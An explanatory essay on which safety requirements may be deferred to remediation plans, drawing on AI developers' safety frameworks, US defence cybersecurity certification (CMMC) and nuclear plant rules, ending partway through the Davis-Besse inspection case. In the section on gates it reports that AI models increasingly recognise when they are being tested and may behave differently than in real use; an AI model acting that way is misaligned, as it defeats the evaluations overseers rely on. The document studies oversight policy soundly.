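# Which AI Safety Requirements Should Never Be Deferred to a Remediation Plan

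## How a remediation plan defers a safety requirement

A remediation plan is a written promise to meet a safety or security requirement by a stated date, which a regulator, customer or manager accepts in place of meeting it now. US government agencies have written such plans for weaknesses in their computer systems since 2001. Nuclear and drug regulators accept similar promises, and AI companies have begun to make them about their own models. These plans are limited because some harms can happen before the stated date.

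Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has finished a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. The company's safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards it will apply, requires misuse monitoring for a model this capable. Misuse monitoring is software that reads customers' requests and the model's answers, and alerts staff when somebody seems to be preparing an attack. In tests, the company's monitoring catches 70% of staged attacks, below the framework's minimum of 95%. The engineers want another 90 days, but customers are waiting, and the company proposes to release the model now and finish the monitoring by day 90. Should it be allowed to release the model under this plan?

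Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recently chose to wait for a broadly similar reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company also delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, and that Amodei might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether that condition had been met, because it depends on the company's own judgment.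 Both steps were voluntary, so another company with unfinished safeguards could have gone ahead with a release.

### Deferral and its neighbours

The developer could get several answers besides a plain yes or no.

| Term | Meaning | For the developer with unfinished monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | A requirement that an organisation must meet before an activity may start or continue, whatever plan it offers | No release until the monitoring catches 95 attacks in 100, even if that takes a year |
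| Deferral | Permission to proceed while a requirement is unmet, on condition of meeting it later | Release today, working monitoring by day 90 |
| Waiver | Permission to proceed without meeting a requirement and without a promise to meet it later | Release today, and nobody expects the monitoring to improve |
| Interim measure | A substitute protection for the period while a deferred requirement is unmet | Only vetted security firms get the model until day 90 |
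| Closeout | The check that the organisation has in fact met a deferred requirement | Testers repeat the staged attacks on day 90 |
| Reclassification | Changing a system's risk category so that a requirement no longer applies to it | New tests put the model below the level of hacking ability at which the framework calls for monitoring |

Deferrals and waivers both let a model be released with weak monitoring, but only a deferral keeps the gap recorded as open until somebody closes it. US defence contractors can get something close to a waiver, an "enduring exception", for equipment that they cannot feasibly bring into compliance, such as medical devices. Under the definitions in eCFR's *Acronyms and definitions*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, the contractor must document the circumstance but does not need a plan to fix it. Assessors then score the requirement as met,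 according to the scoring rules in eCFR, so the gap is no longer counted.

A promise to meet a requirement with no deadline is somewhere between a deferral and a waiver, and in practice probably closer to a waiver. The defence regulations also distinguish between plans with and without deadlines. An "operational plan of action" for temporary problems has no timeline, while a plan that follows an assessment gives the contractor 180 days.

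Reclassification is harder to judge from outside because it is sometimes correct. Frameworks call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of ability in a field such as hacking or biology, and better testing may show that a model is below that level. Some frameworks also allow shortcuts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks, reproduces a shortcut used by G42, an Emirati developer. G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on the relevant public tests than another company's model that evaluators have definitively placed below that threshold. This seems a reasonable way to save effort, but it would seem less reasonable if a company looked for the comparison only after its monitoring had fallen behind schedule.

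### What a sound plan contains

For the developer, a complete plan might run as follows:

- Gap: the monitoring catches 70 staged attacks in 100, and the framework requires 95.
- Owner: the head of safeguards, by name, with the engineers and money to do the work.
- Milestones: a retrained detector by day 30 and a trial on live traffic by day 60.
- Deadline: day 90.
- Interim measure: until then, the company sells access only to vetted security firms.
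- Closeout check: testers who did not build the monitoring repeat the staged attacks.
- Consequence: if the monitoring fails that check, the company withdraws the model, with no second plan.

Much of the practice of deferring requirements to a remediation plan comes from the plan of action and milestones (POA&M), the US government's standard remediation plan for security gaps. Daniels (2001), then director of the White House budget office, set out the form in *Guidance for Preparing and Submitting Security Plans of Action and Milestones*. Agencies had to describe each weakness, name the office responsible, estimate the money needed, and give milestones and a completion date. NIST, the US standards institute, lists almost the same elements in its current glossary entry, *plan of action and milestones*.

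Daniels did not allow an agency to change its original completion date. The agency had to record new milestone dates in a separate column, so that a reader could see both the original date and the delay. It could write "completed" only after fully resolving the weakness and testing the fix. Every quarter, it had to count the fixes that were on time, on track and late, and explain the late ones.

The form had no column, however, for protection in the meantime or for what would happen if the date passed. Almost any requirement could be deferred on it, even one as clearly meant to be met before operation as management authorisation. One of Daniels's sample entries concerns a system with no written authorisation to operate, and the remedy is a plan to obtain it by the end of December 2001, with the status "ongoing".

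Under the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a contractor's conditional status expires unless a second assessment confirms its fixes within 180 days. The department does not accept remediation plans for some controls, which makes the program the clearest existing example of a rule about which requirements can be deferred.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces an earlier version of Anthropic's framework, since replaced, that offers a useful model for interim measures. If Anthropic could not put a required safeguard in place at once, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve a substitute that was faster or simpler but gave the same level of assurance. Examples included blocking some of the model's responses or using a less capable model for one subject area. If no substitute was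 good enough, the company would withdraw the model. Requiring the same level of assurance is demanding, but a substitute that met this standard would remove most of the objection to deferral. A plan that relies on a weaker substitute ought to state how much weaker it is.

Someone must also be able to reject the plan. A defence contractor answers to its customer, but the developer in the example is applying its own framework and may both write the plan and judge it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

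### The arguments for and against deferral

One argument for deferral is that some gaps are minor. A framework may contain dozens of requirements, and if every one must be met before release, an out-of-date phone list in the emergency handbook blocks the release just as broken monitoring does. Delay also harms people outside the company. A hospital's technicians could use the same hacking ability that worries the developer to find holes in their own network, but they would have to wait 90 days for it.

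Deferral also makes it easier to report gaps honestly. Engineers who know that reporting a gap will cancel the launch have a reason not to look hard for gaps. Daniels asked agencies to report newly discovered weaknesses every quarter, and they would probably have found fewer if each discovery had shut a system down. Under a strict gate the pressure to launch remains, and people may respond by deciding that a test score of 93 is close enough to the required 95, or by arguing that the model belongs in a lower risk category.

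Part of this case applies poorly to new AI models, because Daniels was dealing largely with systems that agencies already ran, where a shutdown would have interrupted a working service. No customers depend on an unreleased model. Delaying its release still has drawbacks, but waiting longer for something is usually easier to bear than losing something already in use.

The argument against deferral is that the model is more exposed to misuse until the work is finished. Suppose criminals make 20 serious attempts a month to misuse the model. Monitoring that met the framework's minimum would miss one of them, and the unfinished version misses six. Over 90 days, the unfinished version would miss 18 attempts instead of three, and if the deadline slips by another 90 days, the total reaches 36. With the interim measure of selling only to vetted firms, attempts might fall to two a month, and the unfinished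 monitoring would miss fewer than two over the first 90 days. On these invented numbers, a restricted release with unfinished monitoring is safer than an open release that fully complies, though it serves far fewer people. The calculation treats every miss as equally harmful, which is a poor assumption if one of them could close a hospital.

The other objection is that the company has less motive to finish the work after release. Before release, unfinished monitoring holds up revenue, so the whole company wants it done. Afterwards, the same engineers have another launch to prepare, and the monitoring becomes one team's overdue task. The threat to withdraw the model also weakens, as everyone involved, including the people who set the deadline, can foresee. By day 90, customers have built products on the model, and switching it off hurts them more than refusing the release on day zero would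 have.

It is unclear how often developers would miss such dates. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies fulfilled their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly across measures. Those commitments were mostly broader than a dated plan with a named owner, so the finding is only suggestive, but it is still a reason not to rely on a promise alone. The developer's first offer, "Release now, finish by day 90", should be refused because it is only a promise, with no interim measure and no consequence for missing the date.

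### Where a gate can stand

The AI requirements at issue fall mostly under evaluations, security and monitoring. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. They include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and search for weaknesses. Until someone runs an evaluation, nobody knows which safeguards the model needs. Even a completed evaluation leaves some uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently than they would in real use.

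Security here mainly means protecting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so even good misuse monitoring does not help after a theft.

While the model is in use, staff and automated systems monitor for misuse by customers and harmful behaviour by the model itself.

A company can place a gate for any of these before training, before internal use, before release, or during operation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows a similar order. It starts with sealed-off test environments during research, then moves to alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, further protections for external deployment, and finally incident response.

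A gate before training suits security in particular, because weights can be stolen as soon as training starts. G42 commits to pausing further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security, whereas inadequate safeguards against misuse restrict only deployment. Magic, a smaller developer, applies the idea to evaluations. If its models pass a set score on coding tests before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it halts further development until those tests are ready.

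Internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, including before any public release, is easy to overlook. The 90-day plan in the example concerned customers, but the developer's own staff may have been using the model for weeks, perhaps to write the company's code. When a model reaches Google DeepMind's thresholds for speeding up AI research, large-scale internal deployment must wait until a governance body accepts the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control of it. Staff opinion is not a measurement, but if these people are right about the models they work with, a safety requirement that applies only at public release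 applies too late.

The most familiar safety gate is the one before release. Of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Some are numerical. xAI, for example, accepts a model for deployment only if it answers fewer than one in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in an internal test.

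Once a model is in use, a gate works by halting its deployment. Microsoft runs a first round of capability tests at least every six months on the models its framework covers, because new tools and further training can make an existing model more capable. It commits to pausing deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The deadline in a remediation plan works the same way. If the developer's monitoring still catches only 80 attacks in 100 on day 90, somebody has to take a working product away from paying customers, and the plan should name that person before the release.

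## US defence cybersecurity: controls that may wait 180 days and controls that may not

Companies that build weapons for the United States hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, test data and production schedules, which the government calls controlled unclassified information. Through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Department of Defense checks that contractors protect it. A firm without the required CMMC status cannot win the contract, so the rules on which gaps a firm may fix later affect which firms are eligible.

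CMMC has three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, for firms that hold only routine contract information. Level 2 has 110 requirements, drawn from the NIST standard SP 800-171, for firms that hold controlled unclassified information. Level 3 adds 24 more for firms on high-priority programs that face the most capable attackers.

### How the points decide what may wait

At Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it does not meet. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* bases each deduction on the damage the gap could do. The contractor loses five points if the gap could lead to "significant exploitation of the network" or theft of the protected information, three if the effect would be "specific and confined", and one if it would be limited or indirect.

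By that measure, 44 requirements can carry a five-point deduction, 14 carry a three-point deduction, and the remaining 52 count as one-point items. Controlling who can log in and protecting against malware are five-point requirements, background screening of staff is a three-point requirement, and locking idle screens is a one-point requirement. Because so many of the deductions are large, a firm that had written its security plan and done nothing else would score −203.

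A firm with a perfect score receives final status. A firm with gaps may receive conditional status, which lets it win contracts and handle the protected information while it fixes them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, section 170.21 of title 32, sets three conditions:

- The firm scores at least 80% of the maximum, which is 88 points.
- Every gap in its remediation plan is a one-point item. The only exception is encryption that the firm already uses but that lacks federal validation, which costs three points.
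- The plan contains none of six named one-point items.

The second condition matters most. Camejo (2026), in *CMMC Conditional Status*, calls the point values "almost irrelevant" at this stage, since a firm with a heavier gap fails whatever its total. The 88-point minimum therefore mainly limits the number of small gaps. Of the 52 one-point items, 46 are deferrable, but a firm can have at most 22 of those open at once. Some hypothetical firms show how the conditions combine.

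| What the firm lacks | Score | Conditional status |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty deferrable one-point items | 90 | Yes |
| Twenty-three deferrable one-point items | 87 | No: below 88 |
| Malware protection, a five-point item | 105 | No: too serious to defer |
| Escorts for visitors | 109 | No: one of the six named items |
| Validation of encryption already in use, and 19 deferrable one-point items | 88 | Yes |
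| A second log-in check for ordinary staff, though remote and privileged users have one | 107 | No: costs three points |

An attacker may need only one serious gap to take over a network, while an unlocked screen or a weak password rule usually helps only a little. This is why the firm with 105 points fares worse than the firm with 90, although that may seem unfair when the second firm has twenty times as many gaps. A pass mark alone would not reflect this difference in risk, because a firm could make up for one missing control by doing well on nineteen others.

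The last two rows are harder to reconcile. Under the scoring rules, encryption and multi-factor authentication (the second log-in check) can both be partly effective, and a firm loses three points for a partial version of either, but it can defer only the encryption gap. The most likely explanation is that a firm with unvalidated encryption has already encrypted its data and mainly lacks an official certificate, which it cannot issue to itself. By contrast, anyone with the password can log in to an ordinary employee's account that has no second check.

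A rule like this depends on sound weights, and some of these look debatable. Protecting stored data and protecting backups are each worth one point, so a contractor may leave either undone for 180 days. Scanning for vulnerabilities is worth five points, but fixing the ones found ("vulnerability remediation") is worth one, although a separate five-point requirement on correcting flaws covers some of the same ground. The department itself seems uncertain about the controls. In July 2026 it asked industry which of them meaningfully reduce risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

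### The small items that may never wait

The six named items at Level 2 are:

- control of connections to outside systems
- control of what the firm posts on public systems
- escorts for visitors
- logs of who enters the premises
- control of keys, locks and badges
- the system security plan

Section 170.21 does not explain why its list of requirements that cannot be deferred includes something as seemingly minor as a visitor log, but a comparison with Level 1 suggests a reason. Level 1 allows no remediation plan, so a firm must meet all 15 basic requirements before it qualifies. The same requirements reappear among the 110 in Level 2, where most are worth three or five points and so already cannot be deferred. The first five items on the list seem to be the Level 1 requirements worth only one point. Without the list, a firm with missile drawings could have postponed its visitor log, even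 though a firm with only routine paperwork must have one to qualify for Level 1.

Level 1, the lowest level, has the strictest rule on deferral. This is defensible because its list of requirements is short and consists of ordinary precautions. A firm that cannot yet control who enters its building is probably not ready to hold any government information.

The system security plan is on the list for a different reason: without it, nobody can identify the gaps that a remediation plan must cover. It describes each of the firm's systems and how the firm meets each requirement, and the assessor compares it with what is actually in place. If a firm has no up-to-date plan, the assessor records that the assessment "could not be completed", and the firm gets no score. An AI developer that proposes to release a model before testing it has much the same problem, because it doesn't yet know which gaps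 it needs to fix.

At Level 3 every requirement counts for one point, so the department could not use points to separate serious gaps from minor ones. A firm needs 20 of the 24, which limits it to four open items, and the Code of Federal Regulations excludes seven requirements by name:

- a security operations centre
- a cyber incident response team
- a risk assessment that draws on current threats
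- a plan for supply chain risks
- the ability to respond to supply chain risks
- a written rationale for the firm's choice of security measures
- protection of specialised assets, such as factory equipment

The security operations centre and the response team would notice and contain an attack that came through some other gap. Most of the remaining items are analyses on which a firm bases its other defences. On this reading, the department refuses to defer the controls that make it tolerable to defer the rest, though the regulation does not explain the Level 3 list either. A firm also needs a perfect Level 2 score before a Level 3 assessment can begin, so it cannot have open gaps at both levels at once.

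### The 180 days and what follows

The 180 days start on the day the firm receives conditional status, and Section 170.21 does not provide for an extension. A firm that assessed itself also checks its own fixes. If the firm needed outside certification, a private assessment company carries out the closeout assessment, and at Level 3 government assessors do it. A firm whose status expires faces whatever remedies its current contracts provide and, as Camejo notes, cannot win further contracts that require the status until it earns a new one. The Department of Defense counts the three years of final status from the date of the conditional status, so taking longer to finish the fixes does not postpone the expiry date.

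Section 170.21 does not require interim measures, so the firm can handle protected information with its gaps open for up to 180 days. The department relies on those gaps being small. That seems acceptable for unlocked idle screens but less so for unprotected backups. According to Camejo, some large defence contractors will not work with subcontractors that have only conditional status. They may doubt that the open gaps are harmless, or they may not want to risk losing a supplier that misses the 180-day deadline.

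Other parts of the US government set much shorter deadlines for flaws that hackers are already exploiting. In November 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which created a catalogue of such flaws and gave federal civilian agencies two weeks by default to fix those with identifiers from 2021 or later, and six months for older ones. CISA's deadlines depend on evidence that attackers are exploiting a particular flaw, whereas CMMC allows 180 days whether or not anyone is exploiting the gap. A remediation plan could combine the two approaches by setting a long deadline that shortens as soon as somebody detects an attack.

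CMMC also has a looser route for controls that break, the open-ended operational plan of action. Mondaq's *Countdown to Compliance* reports that the department added it in response to complaints that its "draconian" limits on remediation plans did not fit the way firms normally monitor their systems. An assessor scores a control with a "temporary deficiency" as met if the firm reviews the deficiency and shows progress on a fix. This is sensible when a software update disables a control that worked the week before. But the route is also open to five-point controls, which section 170.21 bars from remediation plans. A firm could use it to defer a control it never finished installing, unless assessors refuse to treat that control as temporarily broken.

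### Plans without deadlines

The previous system helps explain these limits. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* recounts that defence contractors with controlled unclassified information have had to follow the NIST standard since 2017, and that for eight years the government mostly relied on them to report their own compliance. A firm that fell short had to write a plan of action. According to the Department of Defense, these plans did not need milestones, and the standard set no explicit time limit for finishing the work. A contractor that failed to make reasonable progress could face contractual remedies, but only if someone noticed. By October 2024 government assessors had examined 357 organisations, while the department expected about 8,350 medium and large firms alone to need outside certification at Level 2.

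Contractors did badly in the few outside checks. CSIS reports that in 2022 the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation of the NIST standards. McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026), in *Rulemaking by Memo*, recall industry assessments in which no company was fully compliant. Ten contractors is a small sample, and the inspector general's result doesn't show how serious the violations were, since a firm that misses even one of the 110 requirements is in violation.

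Contractors' own scores suggest that many of the gaps were large. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports an annual survey for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. The average self-assessed score was positive for the first time in 2025, at 33 out of 110, and rose to 51 in 2026. A firm that scores 51 has lost 59 points, but the deferrable items are worth only 49 in total, counting three for unvalidated encryption. Nine years after the standard became mandatory, such a firm must therefore still lack at least one control that no remediation plan may cover.

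It is hard to say how much of this was due to the missing deadlines, because contractors also had little reason to expect an assessor to visit. The two weaknesses probably reinforced each other. CMMC was meant to correct both, with a 180-day limit on the plans and an outside assessor to confirm that firms had kept to it.

### The suspension of outside assessment

The department phased the program in. From 10 November 2025 contractors could qualify by assessing themselves. From 10 November 2026 many firms at Level 2 would have needed an assessment by an accredited private company. On 13 July 2026 the department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, suspended that second phase. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and announced a 60-day review. Contracting officers also had to remove outside assessments from open solicitations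 and existing contracts, Davis Wright Tremaine reports.

Section 170.21 remains in force, so a contractor still may not defer a five-point control and has 180 days to close its plan. But the program now requires only self-assessments, and the outside assessment has been deferred with no completion date. The Department of War confirms that firms at Level 2 carry out their own closeout. Apart from selected government checks, each contractor therefore decides whether it has met the requirements.

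The department's main reason was cost. McLaughlin and Rishikof report that the Small Business Administration estimated a small contractor's total cost at about $593,800 if it needed an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it could assess itself. Roughly two thirds of the higher cost therefore comes from security measures that contractors have had to take for years and that the department still requires. The remaining $205,000 is still a lot of money for a small machine shop. The Pentagon's own estimate for the assessment was lower, at about $102,000, including some $31,000 for the assessor. CSIS adds that a company seeking its first defence contract has to pay before it knows whether it will win one, which favours established suppliers.

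The other concern was assessment capacity, as officials spoke of about 100 assessors for 100,000 companies. The figure of 100 seems to refer to assessment companies rather than people, because CSIS gives 92 approved organisations and 633 certified assessors for late 2025. Even so, experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the program needed thousands of assessors.

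McLaughlin and Rishikof dispute that there is a shortage of assessors. New Level 2 certifications rose from 123 a month in November 2025 to 279 in June 2026. Assessors completed 1,666 over the period, and McLaughlin and Rishikof estimate that they could have completed 2,939 working at half capacity. This is good evidence that assessors had time to spare before certification became mandatory, but weaker evidence about what would have happened afterwards. At 400 assessments a month, a rate that McLaughlin and Rishikof think assessors could exceed at half capacity, assessing the 8,350 medium and large firms would take about 21 months. Assessing all of the department's 100,000 companies would take about 21 years, though many of them may never need a Level 2 certificate.

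According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had warned that relying on waivers to manage assessor shortages would undermine the program's core purpose. The department barred individual waivers during the review, but by then it had released every firm from the outside assessment, a broader exemption than any individual waiver.

The decision's legal basis is uncertain. McLaughlin and Rishikof argue that the department adopted CMMC through binding regulations, after public notice and comment, and so cannot undo the regulations' central requirement by memo. They concede that the department may slow a timetable that its own rules provide for. Their stronger objection is to the order to remove requirements from existing contracts. Whatever a court would decide, a requirement in federal regulations stopped operating on the day two officials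 signed memos. An AI company's safety framework is even easier to change, because the company can revise it without anyone's permission.

### What contractors and the task force have found since

Contractors have become less sure of the scores they report. In the survey that Poireault describes, 65% of 302 contractors were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. The interviews took place in May 2026, two months before the suspension, so the suspension cannot explain the fall. Firms may have looked more closely at their own claims because outside assessment was approaching. If so, the prospect of assessment helped even before the first mandatory one, and removing it may let the old confidence return. CyberSheath has a commercial interest in contractors being worried, but it had the same interest when confidence was high.

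In the same survey, 53% of contractors called their compliance budgets "just right" and 24% said they had more than enough. These answers are hard to reconcile with the department's statements about prohibitive costs. But the survey covered firms that already do defence work, so it would have missed any company that had given up on the market because of the expense.

The False Claims Act is the main remaining check on contractors' honesty. It lets the government recover money from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* mentions settlements of $4.6 million with MORSE Corp and $875,000 with Georgia Tech Research Corporation, and notes that a firm can be liable for a false certification even if no breach occurs. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, expect this exposure to grow because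 a self-assessing firm has only its own statements to rely on. The threat of a lawsuit deters false claims and may well make firms more careful. But the Act takes effect after a firm has received the contract and the drawings, so it doesn't prevent a careless firm from handling the information.

The review has produced options but no decisions. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in September that over 1,100 responses had come in and that more than half favoured the pause. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, also quotes her as saying "Compliance doesn't equal security". Davies objects that an assessment records one moment while threats keep changing, and that CMMC protects data but not the machines on a factory floor. Both are fair criticisms of a three-year certificate, but self-assessment does not answer them. A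 firm at Level 2 also assesses itself only every three years, and the factory machines are no better covered.

The majority in favour of a pause also calls for some caution, because the department had asked for comments under the heading "Reducing Compliance Burden". Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, drawing on reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from defence companies. Some respondents complained about the price of outside assessments. Others pointed to software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect, and most of those problems would remain even without any assessments.

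The task force's options include clearer marking of protected information, credit for work done under other security standards, and a narrower restart of the second phase. Another would change the 180-day limit for fixing certain gaps. As of late October, the department had adopted none of these options and had set no new date for outside assessments.

Defenders of the program mostly accept that it costs small firms too much. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, called in-person, independent audits a "fundamental necessity" in its comments on the draft rule (MITRE, 2024). Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argues for refining the program without lowering the standard (Arrington, 2026, *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*). CSIS proposes loans and grants for small suppliers, and would discourage large contractors from demanding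 Level 2 of firms that need only Level 1. EDUCAUSE, which represents universities' technology staff, wants more flexible requirements and more help from the department's experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

The case for keeping outside assessment seems stronger, at least for the five-point controls. Firms that assessed themselves reported poor scores for years, and the few outside checks found violations. If assessors are scarce, the department could send them first to the contractors with the most sensitive work, or have them check only the controls that no firm may defer. Either would give up less than dropping the mandatory check for everyone.

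### Extending the framework to AI models

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act that became law in December 2025, directs the department to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. The framework must, as far as feasible, extend existing programs such as CMMC, and the department must use its procurement rules to require contractors to follow it. Other federal rules govern how agencies use AI themselves.

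Section 1513 covers source code, training data, model weights, the methods used to develop an AI system, and the software used to evaluate its trustworthiness. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such a system under an agreement with the department. A frontier developer that sells a model to the military would therefore have to protect that model's weights to the department's standard, but the section would not apply to a developer with no defence contracts, however capable its models were.

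Congress asked for requirements in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering could cause, with priority for the most capable systems. The strictest tier should give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence and military command. This standard is higher than Level 2, which covers unclassified information. But the department must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. The same concern for speed led it to suspend outside assessments in July.

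Section 1513 doesn't specify which of the new requirements a contractor could defer. The Level 2 scoring is a possible starting point, because it already deducts five points for a missing control if its absence could let somebody steal the protected information. Applied to AI, that test would stop contractors from deferring the main protections for model weights, and a remediation plan could cover only controls with a limited or indirect effect on theft. A contractor would need the main protections working before it received the contract, so the 180-day limit would matter little for them.

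None of these AI security requirements is close to taking effect. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a status update, due by 16 June 2026. Less than four weeks after that date, the department suspended outside assessment in CMMC, the program the framework is supposed to extend. CMMC began with a provision in the defence policy act for 2020, and its requirements entered contracts almost six years later. At the same pace, AI security requirements would reach contractors towards the end of 2031.

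## Nuclear power: time limits on missing equipment and the deferred inspection at Davis-Besse

American nuclear plants often run with some safety equipment out of service. Pumps wear out and valves need maintenance, and shutting down for every repair would lose a lot of operating time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, therefore gives operators a limited time for each repair, somewhat as the Department of Defense gives contractors 180 days. The nuclear limits are usually much shorter, though, and a plant that exceeds one generally has to shut down.

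### How technical specifications work

The time limits are in each plant's technical specifications, which form part of its operating licence. For each safety system, the specifications list what must be working, what the operator must do if it isn't, and how long the operator has to do it (the completion time). If the time runs out, the operator must put the reactor in a state where it no longer needs that system, which usually means shutting it down. An operator that acts within the completion time is complying with its licence, so it doesn't need permission to keep the reactor running during that time.

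Many safety systems come in duplicate, so that a plant can lose one component and still cope with an accident. The NRC wrote its standard specifications to preserve this margin. When one of a pair breaks down, the completion time limits how long the plant may run without a spare. The remaining component serves as the interim measure, and it is already in place before the other fails.

The containment spray system, for example, cools the reactor building with water after an accident, using two separate sets of pumps and pipes called trains. Under the standard specifications for one reactor design, an operator had 72 hours to repair a failed train, and the NRC later prepared a model amendment that would extend this to seven days. Operators have much less time to fix some other problems.

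| Problem | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| One of two containment spray trains is out of service | Repair it within 72 hours (seven days under the amendment) or shut down |
| Coolant is leaking through the wall of the reactor vessel or its attached piping | Shut down within 36 hours |
| The specifications list no action for the failure | Start shutting down within an hour and reach cold shutdown within 37 hours |

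Even the most urgent of these limits allows more than a day because operators cool a large reactor in stages. The default rule in the last row, which the NRC applies when a plant is at power, is nearly an order to shut down immediately. A leak through the vessel wall is urgent because a reactor has only one vessel.

### The added-risk formula

Engineers can work out a completion time from the risk that the missing equipment adds:

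added risk = (accident rate with the equipment out − normal accident rate) × time out

The accident in question is usually damage to the reactor core. Suppose a plant's normal rate of core damage is 2 in 100,000 per year, and it rises by 4 in 100,000, to 6 in 100,000, while a certain pump is out. If a single outage may add a risk of at most 1 in a million, the pump can be out for 0.025 years, or about nine days. A more important pump, whose loss would add 1 in 1,000 per year, could be out for about nine hours.

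A common limit on the added chance of core damage from a single outage is one in a million. NRC staff use *Regulatory Guide 1.177, Revision 2* (2021), the current version of a guide that dates from the 1990s, to help assess requests for longer completion times. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, gives an earlier limit of 5 in 10 million, half the later figure. That limit would have allowed the first pump to be out of service for about four and a half days.

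The formula depends on knowing the accident rate with the equipment out. For a standard pump, engineers have decades of failure records and know fairly well what other equipment would take over. They have much less evidence if nobody knows the equipment's condition, and a developer that applied the formula to gaps in AI monitoring would face the same difficulty. The formula is also inaccurate if the accident rate rises during the wait, as it does when a crack is growing. Two gaps at once can add far more risk than the sum of each alone if each was the backup for the other. The limit also applies to one outage at a time, so a plant that used its nine days five times in a year would add a 5 in a million risk of an accident.

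### The request to inspect by the end of 2001

In 2001, FirstEnergy operated Davis-Besse, a nuclear reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio. Its core sat in a steel vessel of hot, pressurised water, under a bolted lid called the vessel head. The head was about six inches thick, and 69 tubes called nozzles passed through it, most of them for the rods that control the reaction. The water contained boric acid, which also helps control the reaction but can corrode the head if the water leaks.

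In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around some of its nozzles. A crack like this could grow until the nozzle broke off and shot out of the head, letting cooling water escape. That August the NRC asked the operators of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

An operator has to shut the reactor down to do this inspection. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002, but the evidence suggested that Davis-Besse had the same problem as Oconee. GAO reports that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack. FirstEnergy had not recently looked at all its own nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely.

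### The shutdown order and the compromise

*Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013) reproduces a December 2002 report by the inspector general, the NRC's internal watchdog, on how the agency handled the request. On 16 November 2001, the director of the NRC's reactor office forwarded a draft order that would have shut the plant down by the end of the year. According to a covering memo, adequate protection of the public "cannot be assured" without the inspection. The agency's lawyers raised no objection.

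On 27 November a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft order and asked what the company could do to avoid it. By that afternoon the NRC had a list. FirstEnergy offered to:

- shut down by 16 February 2002, six weeks earlier than it had planned
- inspect every nozzle during that shutdown
- lower the reactor's temperature from 605°F to 598°F, to slow the cracking
- keep backup safety systems available by putting off maintenance on them
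- train staff further and assign an operator to respond if a nozzle failed

The next day, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer and voted twice. They first voted on whether to accept it or issue the order, and three people chose the order. They then voted only on whether a nozzle failure or other serious event was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed it was not. The three dissenters told the director they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and the NRC dropped the order.

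The second question set a much lower standard. A serious accident is unlikely in any given seven weeks even at a badly run plant, so a reactor could be many times riskier than the NRC normally allows and still pass. The question in the draft order was whether FirstEnergy had given good enough reasons to keep running without an inspection, and the staff had already concluded that it had not.

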